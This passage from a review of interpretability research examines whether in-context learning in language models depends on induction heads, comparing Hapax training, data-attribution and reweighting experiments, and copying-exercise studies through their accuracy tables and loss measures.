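Copying labels raises the ordinary model's score on standard prompts, where a copied label is sometimes right. It lowers the score on target-excluded prompts, because the model may recognise a text's sentiment but still copy the wrong label.

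Target-excluded prompts have the opposite effect on the Hapax model, as the sentiment task shows.

| Sentiment task | Standard | Target-excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 billion weights | 64.6% | 2.7% |
| Hapax, 1 billion weights | 17.4% | 36.8% |
| Ordinary, 2.8 billion weights | 61.9% | 20.6% |
| Hapax, 2.8 billion weights | 28.8% | 86.7% |

The larger Hapax model is three times as accurate when it never sees the right label, probably because its training taught it to avoid repetition. If all five examples are labeled "negative", avoiding that label leaves "positive", which is correct. The model tends to avoid both labels when both appear in the examples. Its lead of 7 to 12 points on target-excluded prompts therefore exaggerates how much better it is at the tasks.

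A fairer comparison uses the 11 tasks on which each of the smaller models scored the same with both kinds of prompt, presumably because the examples almost never contain the answer. These are eight translation tasks, forming the past tense, forming plurals and capitalising words. The Hapax model averages 23.9% on them and the ordinary model 21.1%. The Hapax model is better at the past tense (78.2% against 55.3%) and plurals (76.6% against 63.9%), but worse at capitalising words, the task closest to copying (59.0% against 78.2%).

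These results show fairly clearly that a model can learn to form plurals and past tenses from examples without first becoming good at literal copying. The evidence on translation is much weaker because both models did badly at it, reaching only about 11% and 12% even on French, which was their best language or close to it. With scores this low, we can't tell whether translation normally builds on copying.

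### When the abstractive abilities appear

Both models began to improve on target-excluded prompts at about the same time. The researchers repeated the comparison with two other random seeds on different hardware. In these runs, both kinds of model stayed below 3% until step 3,000 (about 6.3 billion tokens) and then improved together. The ordinary models' token-loss difference had already peaked at step 1,600.

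The ordinary models learned to copy long before they could do the abstractive tasks, and the Hapax models, which had almost no strong induction heads, learned those tasks no later. If learning the tasks had depended on induction heads forming first, the Hapax models should have lagged behind. Target-excluded prompts favour the Hapax models, so they could have hidden a short lag, but probably not a long one.

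These results come from three pairs of smaller models and one pair of larger ones. The main run also ended at step 19,900, not long after Yin and Steinhardt found function-vector heads appearing in Pythia, so it would not show any advantage that early copying gives a model later in training.

### What the token-loss difference tracks

In the ordinary models, the token-loss difference jumped early in training, as Olsson and colleagues had found. In the Hapax models, it stayed near zero and then became negative, even as their few-shot accuracy improved. The token-loss difference is therefore a poor guide to when abstractive abilities appear.

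The jump is large because repetition is common, and because a token late in a text has more earlier text to repeat.

**Illustration.** Suppose that copying can predict 10% of tokens at position 50 and 30% at position 500, and that it lowers the loss on each of them by 2 nats. Learning to copy then raises the token-loss difference by

$$(0.30 - 0.10) \times 2 = 0.4 \text{ nats}$$

even if the model learns nothing else. These percentages are invented, but in the runs with other seeds, the ordinary models' token-loss difference levelled off at about 0.42 nats.

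*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* tests this explanation by recalculating the token-loss difference for texts in which copying can predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The ordinary model's sudden jump disappears and the difference rises gradually instead, with no statistically significant gap between the two models. Most of the jump that Olsson and colleagues treated as the start of in-context learning therefore probably came from the model learning to copy.

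The original measure is also misleading for the Hapax model. This model has learned to avoid repetition, so it makes more mistakes where repetition is common. Its loss therefore rises most at late positions. The negative values result from this avoidance and don't mean that the model fails to use the earlier text.

### What Hapax leaves in place

Some prefix matching remains even though the training no longer rewards it, possibly because previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word. Once these heads record at each position which token came before it, heads in later layers may start to match on that information even without any reward for copying.

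To test this, the researchers took the output of a layer with a strong previous-token head from the ordinary model at step 5,000 and inserted it into the same network before any training. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads, whose weights were still random, rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that scored highest in this test were also among the top five in the fully trained model.

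The random starting weights therefore seem to give certain heads a slight tendency towards prefix matching. The Hapax model started from the same weights, and two of its three strongest heads also showed this tendency. But 0.122 is far below 0.8, so the tendency does more to explain which heads end up matching prefixes than how one of them became so strong.

Hapax also keeps most of the training incentive to match by meaning. If a prompt contains "cold water" and then "kaltes Wasser", "Wasser" still counts toward the training loss because the token pair "kaltes Wasser" hasn't appeared before. The experiment therefore tests whether abstractive abilities depend on literal copying. It doesn't rule out the broader suggestion by Olsson and colleagues that some heads find and use approximate matches.

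A stricter version of Hapax also ignores tokens in pairs that only resemble an earlier pair, such as "National" with and without a space in front. This excluded 52.5% of tokens from the loss. Average accuracy fell to 10.9% on standard prompts and 12.8% on target-excluded ones, below the ordinary model on both, although translation rose from 6.1% to 7.9%. The overall decline might mean that approximate matching matters, but the model also lost more than half of its training signal. The researchers didn't train a model with that many tokens ignored at random, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

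Even a perfect result would show only that literal copying isn't necessary for the abstractive tasks. An ordinary model might still use the induction circuit for them because it is available. There is some evidence for this, since disabling the two strongest previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero but did less damage to the Hapax models. The two kinds of model may therefore reach similar scores in different ways.

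### Changing how much repeated text counts

Researchers have also made induction heads form earlier. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used a model with two attention layers and 3 million weights. They first measured how each head would respond if a given token counted slightly more in training. The second most important pattern in these responses separated tokens in repeated phrases from most other tokens. They then trained new models in which the tokens that fitted this pattern most strongly counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, training four models for each setting.

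With a weight of zero, almost no induction heads formed. With weights of two and four, they formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of four often had three. The effect changed with the weight across 16 models, which is good evidence that predictable repetition drives the formation of induction heads.

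Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. In a model this small, induction seems to drive much of their development, but the Hapax experiments suggest that larger models may also form them for other reasons. Setting the weight to zero also changed how heads responded to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets. Wang and Murfet studied when the heads form but didn't test few-shot learning, so their results don't show what the heads are for.

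*Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports a similar intervention in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. It first estimates how much each training sample *z* contributes to an induction head:

$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here *f* is how strongly the head promotes the right token in repeated sequences, and *L*(*z*) is the model's loss on the sample. The gradients ∇ show how *f* and *L*(*z*) would change with the head's weights, and *H* describes how the loss curves around the current weights. A positive score means giving the sample more weight in training should strengthen the head.

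The samples with the highest scores were mostly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, computer code and meaningless strings. The researchers retrained the models with up to 10% of the samples duplicated or ignored. Induction heads formed earlier when the most influential samples were duplicated and later when they were ignored. Duplicating or ignoring random samples had little effect. Inserting other samples with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens worked less well, so the score measures more than simple repetition.

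Ignoring the influential samples only delayed induction heads, which ended up about as strong as usual, but Hapax and a weight of zero largely prevented strong ones. This is likely because the first method removed at most a tenth of the samples during a short part of training. The ordinary prose that remained evidently repeats names and phrases often enough to produce induction heads eventually.

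### Faster induction heads and in-context learning

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* presents these experiments as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. When the heads formed earlier or later, the improvement in in-context learning shifted in the same direction.

But these experiments score a model by its loss at the 500th token minus its average loss over the first 50. This is nearly the token-loss difference with its sign reversed, and the Hapax results show that such a measure mostly tracks copying. The experiments therefore show that models which learn to copy sooner also benefit from copying sooner. The paper reports no few-shot accuracy for the retrained models, so the experiments don't show that faster induction heads help a model translate or label examples.

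The experiments cannot isolate induction heads as the cause, because training on extra XML and LaTeX affects the whole model, and other components may also have become better at predicting repeated text. The paper acknowledges that such hidden factors may have influenced the result. In the largest of the four models, some heads became weaker and others stronger, so one head's score doesn't fully describe what changed.

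### Extra copying practice

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, measured few-shot accuracy. They added short copying exercises to the training text, each with 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, an exercise came before about half of the ordinary texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. A second version repeated the tokens in reverse order, and a third mixed the two kinds of exercise.

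The experiments used models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights, with three random seeds for each size. Models of the same size received the same amount of computation, so the exercises displaced some ordinary text.

At the two smaller sizes, the exercises made induction activity appear in earlier layers and in slightly more heads, but didn't consistently improve few-shot accuracy. At the largest size, ordinary training did best on 19 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, even though some of them involve picking a word from a list, which practice at copying might plausibly improve. Scores on 14 standard benchmarks averaged 24.2% with ordinary training and 24.3% with the best set of exercises. Models this small do poorly on most such benchmarks, so the scores might not reveal a real difference.

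At the largest size, the exercises may not have produced more induction, so the lower few-shot score there is weak evidence that extra induction is useless. Among the strongest heads in each layer, 12 had a positive induction score after ordinary training, but only six did after the most successful version of the exercises. The ordinary model's early peaks were also higher.

Training on a smaller amount of ordinary text may also have hurt the models. Average loss on held-out text was about 0.06 nats higher with the exercises at the largest model size and about 0.17 nats higher at the smallest. In the smaller models, the reduction in ordinary text could have offset any benefit from stronger induction heads.

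Sabry and Belz also disabled the strongest induction heads in each layer and measured the effect on the 19 tasks. The table gives the change relative to the intact model's accuracy at the largest size.

| Training | Induction heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| With exercises in the same order | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| With exercises in reverse order | −12.9% | +0.7% |
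| With both kinds of exercise | −8.7% | −4.0% |

The ordinary model relied most on its strongest induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises created redundant heads, which could take over from the disabled ones. This is plausible, but the measurements are noisy. In the smallest ordinary model, disabling random heads raised accuracy by 17%. Sabry and Belz also did not exclude heads with high function-vector scores from those they disabled, so part of the damage may have come from losing those heads.

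The study examined only finished models, and "earlier" in its results refers to layers, not training time. It therefore can't show whether practice at copying makes few-shot learning appear sooner.

### Where the results conflict

The experiments' results appear to conflict on whether in-context learning depends on induction heads, mostly because the experiments use different measures.

| Study | Change to training | Effect on induction heads | In-context ability measured | Effect on that ability |
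|---|---|---|---|---|
| *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* | Ignores tokens that copying could predict | Far fewer strong heads | Few-shot accuracy on abstractive tasks | Little change on average |
| *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* | The same | The same | Token-loss difference | Early jump disappears |
| *Mechanistic Data Attribution* | Duplicates or ignores influential samples | Earlier or later | Late loss compared with early loss | Changes with the heads |
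| Sabry and Belz | Adds copying exercises | More activity in smaller models | Few-shot accuracy | No consistent gain |
| Wang and Murfet | Changes the weight of repeated text | Prevented, or earlier and stronger | None | Unknown |

In both experiments that measured loss at late and early positions, the loss changed with the induction heads, but few-shot accuracy didn't reliably change with them in the two experiments that measured it. Literal copying and abstractive few-shot learning can therefore develop largely independently, at least in models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

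The ablations by Sabry and Belz fit less easily, since their ordinary models lost accuracy without induction heads. But they tested whether finished models rely on these heads, and a model can rely on heads that an ability didn't need in order to develop. Their 19 tasks also include extractive ones, and Hapax training reduced performance on extractive tasks too.

Nobody has yet made induction heads form earlier in a model large enough for abstractive tasks and then tracked its few-shot accuracy across checkpoints. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* provides a way to make the heads form earlier, and target-excluded prompts would limit how much copying labels could help. If copying appeared sooner but accuracy on the abstractive tasks still began to improve at around step 3,000, earlier induction heads would evidently not help with those tasks. If accuracy also improved sooner, induction heads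 might speed up the ability without being necessary for it, which the Hapax experiments do not rule out.
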